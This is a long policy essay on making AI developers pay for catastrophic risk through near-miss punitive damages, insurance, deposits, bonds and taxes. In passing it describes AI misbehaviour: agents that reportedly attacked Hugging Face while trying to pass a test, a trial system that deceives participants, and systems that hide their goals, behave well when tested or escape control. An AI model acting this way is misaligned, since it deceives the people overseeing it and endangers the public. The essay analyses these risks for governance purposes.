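- **S** is the punitive damages that one victim receives.
- **N** is the expected cost of all the disasters too large for the company to pay for, as a reasonable person would have estimated it at the time of training or release. Here it is $2 billion.
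- **CP** is the victim's own compensation, here $100,000.
- **CT** is all the payable harm that the company's conduct could be expected to cause, here $10 million.
- **EP** is the percentage by which the risk of an unpayable disaster falls when precautions reduce this victim's kind of harm by 1%. If halving the harm also halves the risk, EP is 1. If halving the harm reduces the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
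- **EA** is the average of this figure across all the payable harms.

The 100 victims all suffered from the same deception, so EP equals EA and the last fraction is 1. Each victim receives $2 billion × 1/100, or $20 million.

The last fraction matters when a system causes more than one kind of harm. Suppose the trial system was expected to cause $10 million of harm by deceiving people and another $10 million through ordinary dosing errors. Preventing deception would reduce the risk of catastrophe in proportion (EP = 1), but preventing dosing errors wouldn't affect it (EP = 0). The average is 0.5. The deceived participants then share $2 billion × ½ × 2, or the full $2 billion, and the victims of the dosing errors receive only compensation. This makes sense because the company can reduce the charge only by preventing the kind of failure that could become a catastrophe.

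The word "expected" in the definition of CT also makes a large difference. Suppose that, before the release, the trial had only a 1-in-10 chance of going wrong in this way. The expected payable harm was then $1 million, so under the formula each victim receives $200 million, or $20 billion in total. This is the right amount because the company pays it in only one case out of ten, so its expected payment is $2 billion. If each victim received $20 million, the expected payment would be only $200 million. Weil's definition refers to expected harm, but he also suggests, inconsistently, that a jury could base CT on the harm the system actually did, which would undercharge the company unless the near miss was certain to happen.

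### Whether the charge counts future people

Weil defines N in terms of the expected harm from a company's conduct, without specifying whose harm counts. On AXRP, he said that a developer who destroys the world doesn't fully feel the loss of "eight billion people and all future civilization", and that the law should make developers feel it. This suggests he would count future people. But he also described the charge as bringing forward compensation victims could have claimed if the courts had survived. On that basis, it would exclude most future people, who have no claim to bring forward.

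The size of the award depends hugely on whether future lives count. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of case Weil has in mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that the attack cost Hugging Face $10 million and that a reasonable person would have said beforehand that running those agents carried a 1-in-10-million risk of human extinction. At $10 million a life, N is $8.2 billion if only living people count, which OpenAI could pay. If 10^16 future lives count equally, N is $10 quadrillion, thousands of times what OpenAI is worth.

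A legislature could specify whose lives count and at what value. If it did not, a judge would probably find it easier to count only the living, because juries already value injuries to people who exist.

### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had a similar idea, which he described in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. He was thinking of a system that improves itself very quickly, changes its values and escapes its owners' control. Since so many things have to happen for this to end in catastrophe, he expects near misses to be much more common, and he would charge more the closer the miss. The damages are

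D = (M + H) × F^k

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum above zero, F is a multiplier above one, and k is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent monitoring, had greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control, and stole other people's property.

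Hanson leaves the values of M and F open. If M is $1 million, F is 5 and the clinical trial does $10 million of harm, the company owes $1.4 billion when three conditions apply, $6.9 billion when four do, and $4.3 trillion when all eight do. M ensures that a very close miss costs a lot even if it hardly hurts anyone.

This formula spares a jury from having to estimate the probability of extinction, about which experts disagree enormously. Hanson, who is less worried about AI than many, wants a policy that costs little if the risk is low and helps a lot if it is high. Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, because it weights every condition equally and several aren't yes-or-no matters. He is right that this leaves plenty to argue about, since in the example a single disputed condition, such as whether monitoring was negligent, changes the award fivefold.

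The formula also treats a company that took a 1-in-1,000 risk the same as one that took a 1-in-a-million risk if their systems failed in the same way, though the first should owe a thousand times more. A legislature that doesn't trust juries to estimate small probabilities might still prefer Hanson's formula, and Weil accepts that lawmakers could write a fixed formula into law if someone found one good enough.

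Hanson and Weil would both send some of the money elsewhere, so that a few unlucky people don't become extremely rich. Hanson favours a wider group of recipients, and *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses putting part of the money into a fund for AI safety.

### The most a company can be charged

The judgment-proof problem returns when the charge for a near miss exceeds what the company can pay. Let p be the risk of catastrophe from a release, L the loss it would cause, and q the chance of a near miss that leads to an award. To make the company expect to pay pL, the award has to be pL/q. If the company is worth $1 trillion, it can pay the full award only while p is no more than

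q × $1 trillion / L

Above that risk, making the system more dangerous adds nothing to the award that a court can collect.

| Chance of a near miss | Highest risk the award can fully charge for, living people | The same, with 10^16 future lives | Most the company can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 10^11 | $1 trillion |
| 10% | 1 in 820,000 | 1 in 10^12 | $100 billion |
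| 1% | 1 in 8.2 million | 1 in 10^13 | $10 billion |

Weil expresses the same limit as a ratio. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company or its insurer can pay. If that sum is $1 trillion, the damages can cover $1 quadrillion, or a little over 1% of what extinction would cost living people. Covering the full cost would take 82,000 near misses for every extinction.

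But a company may still be careful even if the charge falls short of the full harm. Suppose the $100 billion release discussed earlier has a 20% chance of a near miss. The company can then expect to pay up to $200 billion, which is more than it would earn, so it will cancel the release at any risk above 1.2 in a million, just as living people would want. If the chance of a near miss is 5%, it can expect to pay at most $50 billion, so it will go ahead unless the risk of extinction exceeds about 5%, when the danger to its own value makes the release unprofitable. The charge therefore stops working properly once the chance of a near miss falls below 10%, whether or not future people count.

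Something similar happens with safety spending. In the earlier model, where each $1 billion removes 63% of the remaining risk, the company spent $2.3 billion if it bore only its own loss and $13.6 billion if it bore the losses of living people. Suppose this spending doesn't change the chance of a near miss. With the near-miss charge, the company will spend the $13.6 billion if that chance is above about 1.1%. Below that, it is cheaper to spend $2.3 billion, leave the risk at 1 in 1,000 and accept that an award might bankrupt it. If future people's losses also count, the minimum chance rises only to about 2.5%. So if safety is fairly cheap, the proposal can protect future people even though no award could match their losses. It depends most on there being a good chance that a dangerous system will cause a near miss.

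### If no near miss comes

A system that hides its goals until it can take control may never produce a near miss, so the charge would do little to deter a developer that expects this. Weil acknowledges this in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024), and says elsewhere that requiring approval before release, as with new drugs, may be needed as a backstop.

He gives two reasons to expect some near misses. A system may have only a narrow goal, such as finishing a drug trial, and no reason to keep its deception hidden afterwards. A more ambitious system may try to escape before it is ready, because waiting gives its developers time to retrain it with different goals. The Hugging Face attack supports the first reason better than the second, because OpenAI's agents were only trying to pass a test.

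Weil also points out that near misses don't have to occur for the charge to work. If a law sets out the charge in advance, and companies expect that carelessness is likely to cause a near miss, they may be careful enough to avoid ever paying it.

The charge could also encourage companies to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can choose between a clumsy system and a patient one. The clumsy system has a 50% chance of a near miss and a 1-in-100,000 risk of causing extinction. The patient one has a 1% chance of a near miss and a 1-in-10,000 risk of causing extinction. Even counting only living people, the full charge for a near miss with either system would exceed the company's value, so the company can expect to lose $500 billion with the clumsy system and $10 billion with the patient one. It will prefer the patient system, even though that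 system is ten times as likely to cause extinction.

Weil says this sort of failure worries him. His formula gives some protection, because if a company prevents some payable harms without making a catastrophe less likely, the awards for the remaining ones rise. But this protection fails when the awards exceed what the company can pay, as they do here, or when the company prevents near misses altogether. He doesn't think there are strong reasons to expect either problem. That seems too optimistic, because the behaviour that would make a system dangerous, such as concealing its goals, would also keep it out of court.

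Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes the related criticism that harms correlated with catastrophe may be hard to find. Even after the Hugging Face attack, experts could reasonably disagree about whether better containment of those agents would have made extinction any less likely. If it wouldn't have, the elasticity is zero and the case should lead to no punitive damages.

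### Recklessness and the US Constitution

US courts normally award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or reckless disregard for others. That requirement would exclude most AI accidents. If OpenAI's staff honestly misunderstood the alarm before the Hugging Face attack, for example, a court might call their mistake negligence at most. Weil would drop it, because a company can have too little reason to be careful without being malicious, but he doubts that judges will agree. In the 1990s, Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, argued that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes paying, but courts have mostly ignored them.

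The Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down punitive damages of 145 times the compensation and said few awards of ten times or more would be acceptable. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil replies that some precedents allow high multiples. One that supports him is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award more than 500 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded.

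A later case, *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), makes *TXO* less useful to Weil. The Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. It added that the potential harm considered in its earlier decisions was harm to the plaintiff. For one participant in the drug trial, a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction is valued at about $10. Almost all of the award Weil wants would be for the risk to everyone else, and the Court seems to forbid that.

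Weil thinks legislation might help, because one purpose of the constitutional limits is to give companies fair warning of what they may owe, and a statute would give that warning. A statute might solve the problem of the high multiple, but it doesn't clearly solve the problem of harm to outsiders. Trout also doubts that the proposal would survive, and adds that it would require a major change to all of tort law (the law of civil injury), not just in AI cases.

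Politics is another difficulty because, as Weil acknowledges, legislators who reform liability nearly always make it harder to sue. He hopes that if a frightening event leads them to consider banning advanced AI, making companies pay for their risks will look moderate by comparison. He was still promoting the idea in February 2026, at an event listed in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

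### Juries' guesses and companies' lawyers

A jury would have to estimate N, and Weil suggests that AI evaluators could help by studying particular routes to catastrophe. They might find a 1% chance that a system can copy itself and take over computer networks, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that it would do so if it could. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in a million. If this would cause extinction, the route adds $82 billion to N for living people. The total across the routes they studied is a minimum, because they may have missed some.

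Juries are not good at setting such amounts. In *Assessing Punitive Damages (with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law)*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1998) found in an experiment on personal injury cases that people largely agree about how outrageous a company's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but agree much less when they have to turn this into dollars. Trout likewise expects estimates of catastrophic risk in court to be ad hoc and highly variable, and to leave out much of the available information.

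Weil answers that individual juries don't have to be accurate as long as they aren't biased, because a company responds to the average award it expects. He adds that regulators face the same uncertainty and have to decide before they have seen how a system fails. These are good answers for small awards. For large ones, even unbiased mistakes reduce what a company expects to pay. Suppose the correct award is $800 billion, and half of juries award $100 billion while the other half award $1.5 trillion. The average is correct, but a company worth $1 trillion can't pay more than that, so it pays only $550 billion on average.

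Juries may also overestimate the risk of a catastrophe because they know that the system failed. Weil would have them estimate the risk from what the company knew or should have known when it released the system, but people find it hard to ignore how things turned out. Even a systematic overestimate might not be so bad for future people if the alternative is a jury that leaves them out.

Trout's last criticism is that companies may find it more profitable to spend on lawyers than on safety. Suppose a company expects to pay $20 billion. For $1 billion, it can either hire lawyers who would halve that amount or do safety work that would cut it by a tenth. It hires the lawyers first and saves $10 billion. The safety work would now save only $1 billion, which is no more than it costs. A fixed formula would leave lawyers less to argue about, and this may be the best reason to prefer something like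 Hanson's. Trout prefers a government fee that companies pay in advance.

### Developers abroad

A country that charges heavily for near misses could drive developers elsewhere. Weil replies that a foreign developer would still be liable to victims in that country, though victims may struggle to collect if the developer has few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but he concedes that this may not be feasible. A company that earns most of its money from American customers may gain little by moving, since a court could seize those earnings. Collecting would be harder from a Chinese developer that sells nothing in the United States, although its system could endanger Americans just as much.

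Some companies would also escape liability because they contribute to a catastrophe too indirectly. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and the system it rushed out does harm. The victims could sue OpenAI, but not Meta. He suggests regulating openly released models directly to address cases like this.

Liability would do even less if governments took over the leading developers. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and when they do pay damages, the money comes from taxpayers, so the officials who took the risk lose nothing.

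## Insurance, deposits and taxes that charge for risk in advance

Damages for a near miss deter a developer only if a near miss is likely and the developer could pay them. A charge that the developer pays before releasing a system doesn't depend on a near miss happening. Insurance is the most familiar example, and it could make developers more careful about disasters that insurers can afford to cover. Nobody can insure against human extinction, so a government would have to set the price of that risk.

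### What an insurer needs

An insurance premium turns a possible loss into a cost the company pays now. If a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage, an insurer might charge $1.5 million a year to cover the average annual loss of $1 million plus its expenses and profit. A monitoring tool that halves the risk should then save the developer about $750,000 this year, even if the disaster might not have happened for centuries.

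Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting their work and turning away the most careless applicants.

Losses are easier to insure if they are independent of each other. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of a $100 million claim. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects ten claims a year and will almost never get more than 20, so $2 billion is almost always enough to pay them. If all 1,000 firms use the same AI model and one fault affects them all, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer needs $100 billion for the year when everyone claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a $500 million loss from one company, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*.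 They can't price a failure in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims.

An insurer also needs a rough idea of the odds. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reviews how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. They seem to do fairly well when they know what could go wrong, even if they have few past losses to learn from. They did badly with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures of COVID-19, which they had barely considered and which governments hadn't foreseen either. The US government now makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter 2026) proposes that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise alone wouldn't charge developers anything, but a regulator who wanted to charge them could start from the insurers'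 estimates.

Finally, an insurer needs enough money to pay its claims. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, which would pay for 2,000 deaths at $10 million a life. US property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay out. At $10 million a life, the loss of everyone now alive would come to $82 quadrillion, about 75,000 times as much.

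Insurers charge only for the claims they expect to pay, so harm to future people adds nothing to a premium. An insurer that cares only about profit would charge nothing for the risk of extinction.

### The AI insurance market in late 2026

Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers cover today is in policies that don't mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Many insurers now want to exclude this risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that the broadest clause excludes injuries and property damage as well as claims such as defamation. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions of this kind across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's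 IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

An insurer that files an exclusion won't necessarily apply it. The insurer AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion, aicentral reports. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes an exclusion.

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI, but in small amounts. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, or 0.005% of the value of a $1 trillion developer. A Hindustan Times article cites the head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, who said the biggest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody offers it. Existing policies can also have large gaps. Bloomberg Law notes that some exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out every leading model.

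The attack on Hugging Face shows how uncertain a developer's insurance cover is. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that a victim's cyber policy may well cover an attack by a rogue agent. But the developer's own cyber policy won't automatically cover its liability to the victim, and its policy for professional errors generally applies only if the company is accused of a wrongful act.

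Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Such a shortfall could soon matter more. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up conflicts over who will pay.

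Some people in the industry want the US government to provide a backstop that pays for losses above a certain size. The government already does this for terrorism. After the 2001 attacks, Congress agreed to share insurers' largest losses without charging them a premium in advance. Charging nothing in advance was reasonable for terrorism because the owner of an office tower doesn't cause the attack on it, whereas an AI developer does cause the risk it wants to insure. A free backstop would lower the developer's premium without making its system safer, and taxpayers would pay the difference.

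People also disagree about what AI insurance is for. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants insurance to speed up the use of AI. People worried about a catastrophe want premiums to make dangerous releases unprofitable.

### How nuclear power is insured

In the early days of nuclear power, insurers refused to cover reactors. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since amended and extended to 2065. The Act now provides money for victims in two layers:

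- Each operator must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. The cover comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
- If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the rest, up to about $166 million per reactor.

With about 95 reactors, this comes to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing above that, although Congress has promised to consider what more to do. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so their liability is close to strict. Their cover also pays if someone else was at fault, such as the maker of a faulty valve, so victims don't have to work out whom to sue.

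Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for developers of the most advanced AI. They alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that the developers who get ahead may be those who most underestimate the danger, and that insurance would correct this bias. Their premiums would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of their own.

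The nuclear industry also shows how insurers can improve safety. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect plants, and it adjusts premiums according to what they find. Operators also have their own mutual insurer, which requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout notes that after one company's managers ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

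Nuclear insurance is an imperfect model for AI. Engineers understand how a reactor can fail, and a reactor doesn't behave better when an inspector is watching, as a misaligned AI might. The US arrangement has also never faced an accident large enough to draw on its second layer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in payments. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost well over $100 billion, many times what the US system could provide.

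The proposed cap now looks too low. In 2024, Trout wanted it well above what developers could pay, and thought that a cap much above $200 billion would do little to make them more careful. But investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October 2026, so a $200 billion cap would protect it from damages it could afford. Trout also argues that a higher cap would mainly make companies do less rather than take more care, but doing less could be what the public wants when a system might escape human control.

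### When insurance makes an industry safer

In the 2025 study, Trout asks when insurers reduce harm overall, despite moral hazard. Insurance helps most where companies already have poor incentives. If a product hurts the people who buy it, the company already loses customers, so an insurer adds little. Companies have much less reason to guard against rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and their managers easily persuade themselves that nothing will go wrong.

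Whether insurers improve safety depends on who owns them and whether they face competition. Mutuals, which their customers own, have the best record, because members keep the savings from fewer accidents and watch each other closely. Competing insurers have less reason to pay for safety research, because once their customers become safer, a rival can offer those customers lower premiums.

Trout concludes that a badly designed insurance requirement for AI would achieve very little. If the law covered many companies and many small harms, with coverage limits of about $100 million, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could. The largest developers would also insure themselves through subsidiaries called captives, so no outsider would check their work.

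Trout recommends a much narrower requirement, which would apply only to a few leading developers and to named catastrophic risks, such as failures of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover, and cover from an insurer it owned wouldn't count. Insurers would probably refuse to offer policies much above $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurers form a pool if the developers didn't. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also favours a mutual, which would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research.

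(Trout works at an AI insurance start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but says it didn't fund the study.)

The premium would hardly affect the largest developers. At 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year, which is little to a developer whose release earns $100 billion. The insurer would have to influence developers mainly by setting conditions and refusing cover, but it would have little financial reason to do so over extinction risk, because it can lose at most $2 billion. If a system carries a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction, even an insurer that expected to pay the full $2 billion afterwards would put its expected loss at $2 million, and would still accept the $200 million premium.

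Trout acknowledges that extinction cannot be insured against, and argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should also prevent larger ones to the extent that they share causes. Like the charge for near misses, this approach would do little about a system that causes no losses until it can take control.

On AXRP, Weil suggested linking insurance to licensing. A regulator would decide the worst harm a system could do and require enough insurance to cover it. The developer could release the system if an insurer would sell them an affordable policy. But if the worst harm is extinction, no policy is large enough, and the requirement becomes a ban unless the regulator accepts less coverage.

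### Charging for harm that no insurer could cover

Several proposals try to charge developers for larger disasters.

| Scheme | Who pays | When | How it measures risk | Does it charge for extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State insurer | Developers of large models | Before each training run | Computing power and a survey of experts | Yes |
| Shared residual liability | The other leading developers | After one developer causes more harm than it can pay for | Computing power, model size and AI revenue | No |
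| Catastrophe bond | The developer pays interest, and investors can lose their money | Interest from the start, the rest after a specified event | Investors' estimate of the odds | No |
| Deposit | The developer | Before release | A certifier's judgment | Yes, if the certifier considers it |

#### A state insurer

Trout proposes a compulsory government programme for developers who train models above a certain size. They would pay a fee for each training run, based on the number of calculations it uses, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it is in a regular survey.

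Experts might lie or not bother to think, so Trout would pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the experts predicted. Suppose 30% of experts say the risk from a certain size of model is above 1 in 10,000, but the experts' average prediction was 15%. Those who gave that answer score about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 30/15. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others do, so each expert does best by answering honestly if most of the others do.

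Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the agency could ignore a developer's own answers when it calculates that developer's fee. A more basic problem is that even honest answers can be wrong, because paying experts to be sincere doesn't give them better evidence.

The fees would support safety research through quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects many developers want. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the government adds nothing.

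This scheme can charge for the risk of extinction because it collects the money in advance. In that case it works as a tax, since nobody would be left to receive a payout. The agency could also count future people when it estimates how bad each disaster would be. At $10 million a life, a developer would pay $82 billion for a training run with a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction if only living people count, and $100 quadrillion if 10^16 future lives count equally. The agency's choice of whom to count would therefore determine whether the programme charges developers or stops them.

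A fee based on computing power also does little to reward developers for being careful. Trout makes the same criticism of the fees that nuclear operators once paid the government. Those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so they gave operators no reason to run it more safely. An AI fee would have the same flaw unless the experts also judged what each developer does to reduce the risk.

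#### Sharing the bill among developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that if one leading developer causes more harm than it can pay for, the others pay the rest. The idea comes from state funds through which US insurers cover the customers of a bankrupt insurer. Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each, and one causes a $3 trillion disaster. It would pay $1 trillion and go bankrupt, and the other four would split the remaining $2 trillion using a formula that rates how risky each of them is. If they were rated equally risky, each would pay $500 billion.

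Developers would then have a financial reason to watch each other. They know more about AI than any regulator does, and they are few enough to negotiate with each other. A company that discovered a better way to detect deception might share it with its rivals, because the company would pay for part of their failures. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law if necessary.

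Sharing the bill could also make a race worse. Suppose that whichever company releases a system first has a 10% chance of causing the disaster. If only that company pays, it expects to lose $100 billion by going first. If a rival would lose $500 billion in the same disaster, the rival expects to lose $50 billion even if it holds back, which halves its financial reason for letting another company go first.

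The scheme does nothing about extinction, because developers pay only after the harm is done. The five companies could pay at most $5 trillion, which would cover 500,000 deaths at $10 million each. They could probably pay less if a disaster made their shares collapse. Future people's losses would count only if a court had already included them in the damages.

#### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before anything goes wrong. Suppose a developer issues $1 billion of these bonds, and an independent trustee holds the money. If a specified event happens, such as an AI agent shutting down a power grid, the trustee gives the $1 billion to the victims. Otherwise investors get it back after a few years. If safe investments pay 4% and investors see a 2% yearly chance of losing everything, they might demand 9%, which includes an extra 3% for the uncertainty. The trustee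 can earn 4% by investing the money safely, so the developer pays the remaining 5%, or about $50 million a year.

The extra interest is a market price for the risk, and it should fall if the developer persuades investors that its system has become safer. But investors don't need to be paid for the risk of extinction, since every other investment would be worthless too, so the interest reflects only the risk of smaller events. The whole market for these bonds, which mostly cover hurricanes and earthquakes, is also well under $100 billion.

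### A deposit that the developer can lose

The developer can put up its own money instead. Tan proposes that a developer deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before releasing a system. The developer would lose the money if it released the system without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed, and would get it back if the release proved safe.

The custodian holds the money before anyone can die, so a deposit can deter a release that risks extinction. It also corrects a problem in Tan's model, where a disaster hurts both rivals and so gives neither a reason to let the other go first. Only the company that releases the system can lose the deposit. If the winner takes the whole prize, going first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

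(I + (1 − π) × d) / π

where I is the cost of deployment, π is the chance that the system is safe, and d is the deposit. In the earlier example, the system cost $100 billion, had a 90% chance of being safe and offered a $500 billion prize, and a disaster would have cost each of two rivals $10 trillion. Without a deposit, going first pays for any prize above $111 billion. Tan's ideal deposit is the combined loss of both rivals, here $20 trillion, which raises that figure to $2.3 trillion. He accepts that nobody could post a deposit on the scale of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller one would still help.

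The formula requires a $3.5 trillion deposit to deter a release with a $500 billion prize. It assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which has a 10% chance here. But under the rule Tan describes, a developer that releases without a certificate always loses the deposit, so $350 billion would be enough. A company worth more than $1 trillion might be able to raise that much.

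This makes the certifier important, because a developer with a certificate gets its deposit back even if its system carries a 10% risk. A government institute or an outside auditor could do the job. Auditors might be lenient if developers choose and pay them, and a government institute might come under pressure to approve a national champion. Neither can prove much by repeated testing alone. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million trials, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure, and an unsafe system that can detect tests could pass them all.

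It is also unclear when a release has proved safe, because a system that is waiting for an opportunity could behave well for years. A company that left a $350 billion deposit in place for ten years would give up $17.5 billion of income annually, at 5% a year. That cost would discourage some releases, but it would be the same for a safe system and a dangerous one.

The standard for granting the certificate can account for future people's losses, so the size of the deposit doesn't have to. A certifier who counts only living people might approve a risk of 1 in a million, while one who also counts future people would demand stronger evidence. A legislature could set the standard, though it would probably find it easier to list the required tests than to name an acceptable chance of extinction.

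### A tax on risk

A Pigouvian tax on an AI release would equal the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss. For a release with a 1-in-10-million risk of extinction, the developer would owe $8.2 billion in advance for the potential loss to people alive today. Halving the risk would save the developer $4.1 billion, and the government wouldn't have to prescribe how to do it.

A tax works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whether it comes from a car or a power station. A government that thinks the damage is $200 can charge everyone $200 a tonne. Officials can measure emissions even if they disagree about the damage per tonne.

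On AXRP, Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, explained why he prefers liability for AI. People can often trace harm from AI to a particular system and sue the company behind it, whereas nobody can trace a flood to one driver's emissions. AI risk also has no unit to tax, as carbon emissions have the tonne. Weil wants to tax misalignment rather than AI in general, and a tax on size would fall equally on careful and careless developers, because two systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

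Suppose two developers use the same computing power, and each would earn $20 billion from releasing its system. The careful developer's system has a 1-in-10-million risk of extinction, which costs living people $8.2 billion. The careless developer's has a 1-in-a-million risk, which costs them $82 billion. Leaving other benefits aside, the table shows what happens if a regulator can't tell the two apart.

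| Tax on each release | What the developers do | Net benefit to living people |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both release | –$50.2 billion |
| $15 billion, the same for both | Both release | –$50.2 billion |
| $45 billion, the same for both | Neither releases | $0 |
| Equal to each system's expected harm | Only the careful developer releases | $11.8 billion |

A rough price can therefore be much better than none, but only if it is high enough to stop somebody. Trout similarly argues that insurance premiums based on a crude measure, such as the size of a company's operations, can make the company do less of a dangerous activity even if they don't make it more careful. That would help if companies are racing to release systems too quickly.

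Under a uniform tax, a developer that spends $1 billion on reducing its risk gets nothing back. The government could offer a discount for precautions it can check, such as independent monitoring, but developers would then concentrate on whatever earned the discount. The government would also have to keep adjusting the tax. Friedman warns that rules tied to a model's size can miss new designs that become dangerous at smaller sizes. A tax on all computing power would also make long safety tests more expensive, so the government should probably exempt them.

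The weight given to future people would depend on who sets the tax. If US officials applied the government's discount rates to lives, counting future births would raise the tax by about half at 3% and by about a quarter at 7%. If they didn't discount and accepted the estimate of 10^16 future lives, the tax would be more than a million times higher. An official could hardly set a tax that high without clear instructions from a legislature, and voters might object to the slower progress it would bring.

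### When a limit works better than a price

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared a tax with a limit when a regulator doesn't know how much companies would lose by cutting back. A tax fixes the price companies pay for an activity and lets them choose how much of it to do, while a limit fixes the amount, whatever it costs them. Which works better depends on how quickly the harm grows as companies do more.

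Suppose a company profits from training a model on more computing power, but each extra unit earns $1 million less than the one before. The first unit earns either $150 million or $250 million. The company knows which, but the regulator thinks the two are equally likely.

If every unit does $100 million of expected harm, the regulator should charge $100 million per unit. The company will then use 50 units if profits are low and 150 if they are high, which is the right amount in each case. A limit of 100 units would be too loose in the first case and too strict in the second, and either mistake would cost $1.25 billion.

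The same tax would work very badly if the first 100 units were harmless and each unit after that added a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction. If profits were low, the company would stop at 50 units and give up $3.75 billion in profit that it could have made without harm. If profits were high, it would use 150 units, and the last 50 would cost living people an expected $4.1 trillion. A limit of 100 units would be right in both cases. A tax that jumped to $82 billion per unit at the 101st unit would work just as well, but no company would pay it, so it would in effect be a limit.

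Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax over a limit is

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ measures how uncertain the regulator is about the company's profit per unit, c is how fast that profit falls as the company uses more, and b is how fast the harm per unit rises. In the first example, σ is 50, c is 1 and b is 0 (in millions of dollars), which gives the $1.25 billion. When b is larger than c, the result is negative and a limit is better.

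For AI, the choice between a tax and a limit depends on what the regulator can measure. If it could measure the risk of extinction directly, Weitzman's argument would favour a tax, because each extra 1-in-a-million risk costs living people the same $82 billion. But a regulator can measure computing power far more easily than risk, and the danger may rise suddenly when a model becomes able to deceive its developers or copy itself to other computers, which favours a limit. The regulator still has to guess how much computing power makes a model dangerous, and a limit of 100 units would also fail if the danger begins at 80.

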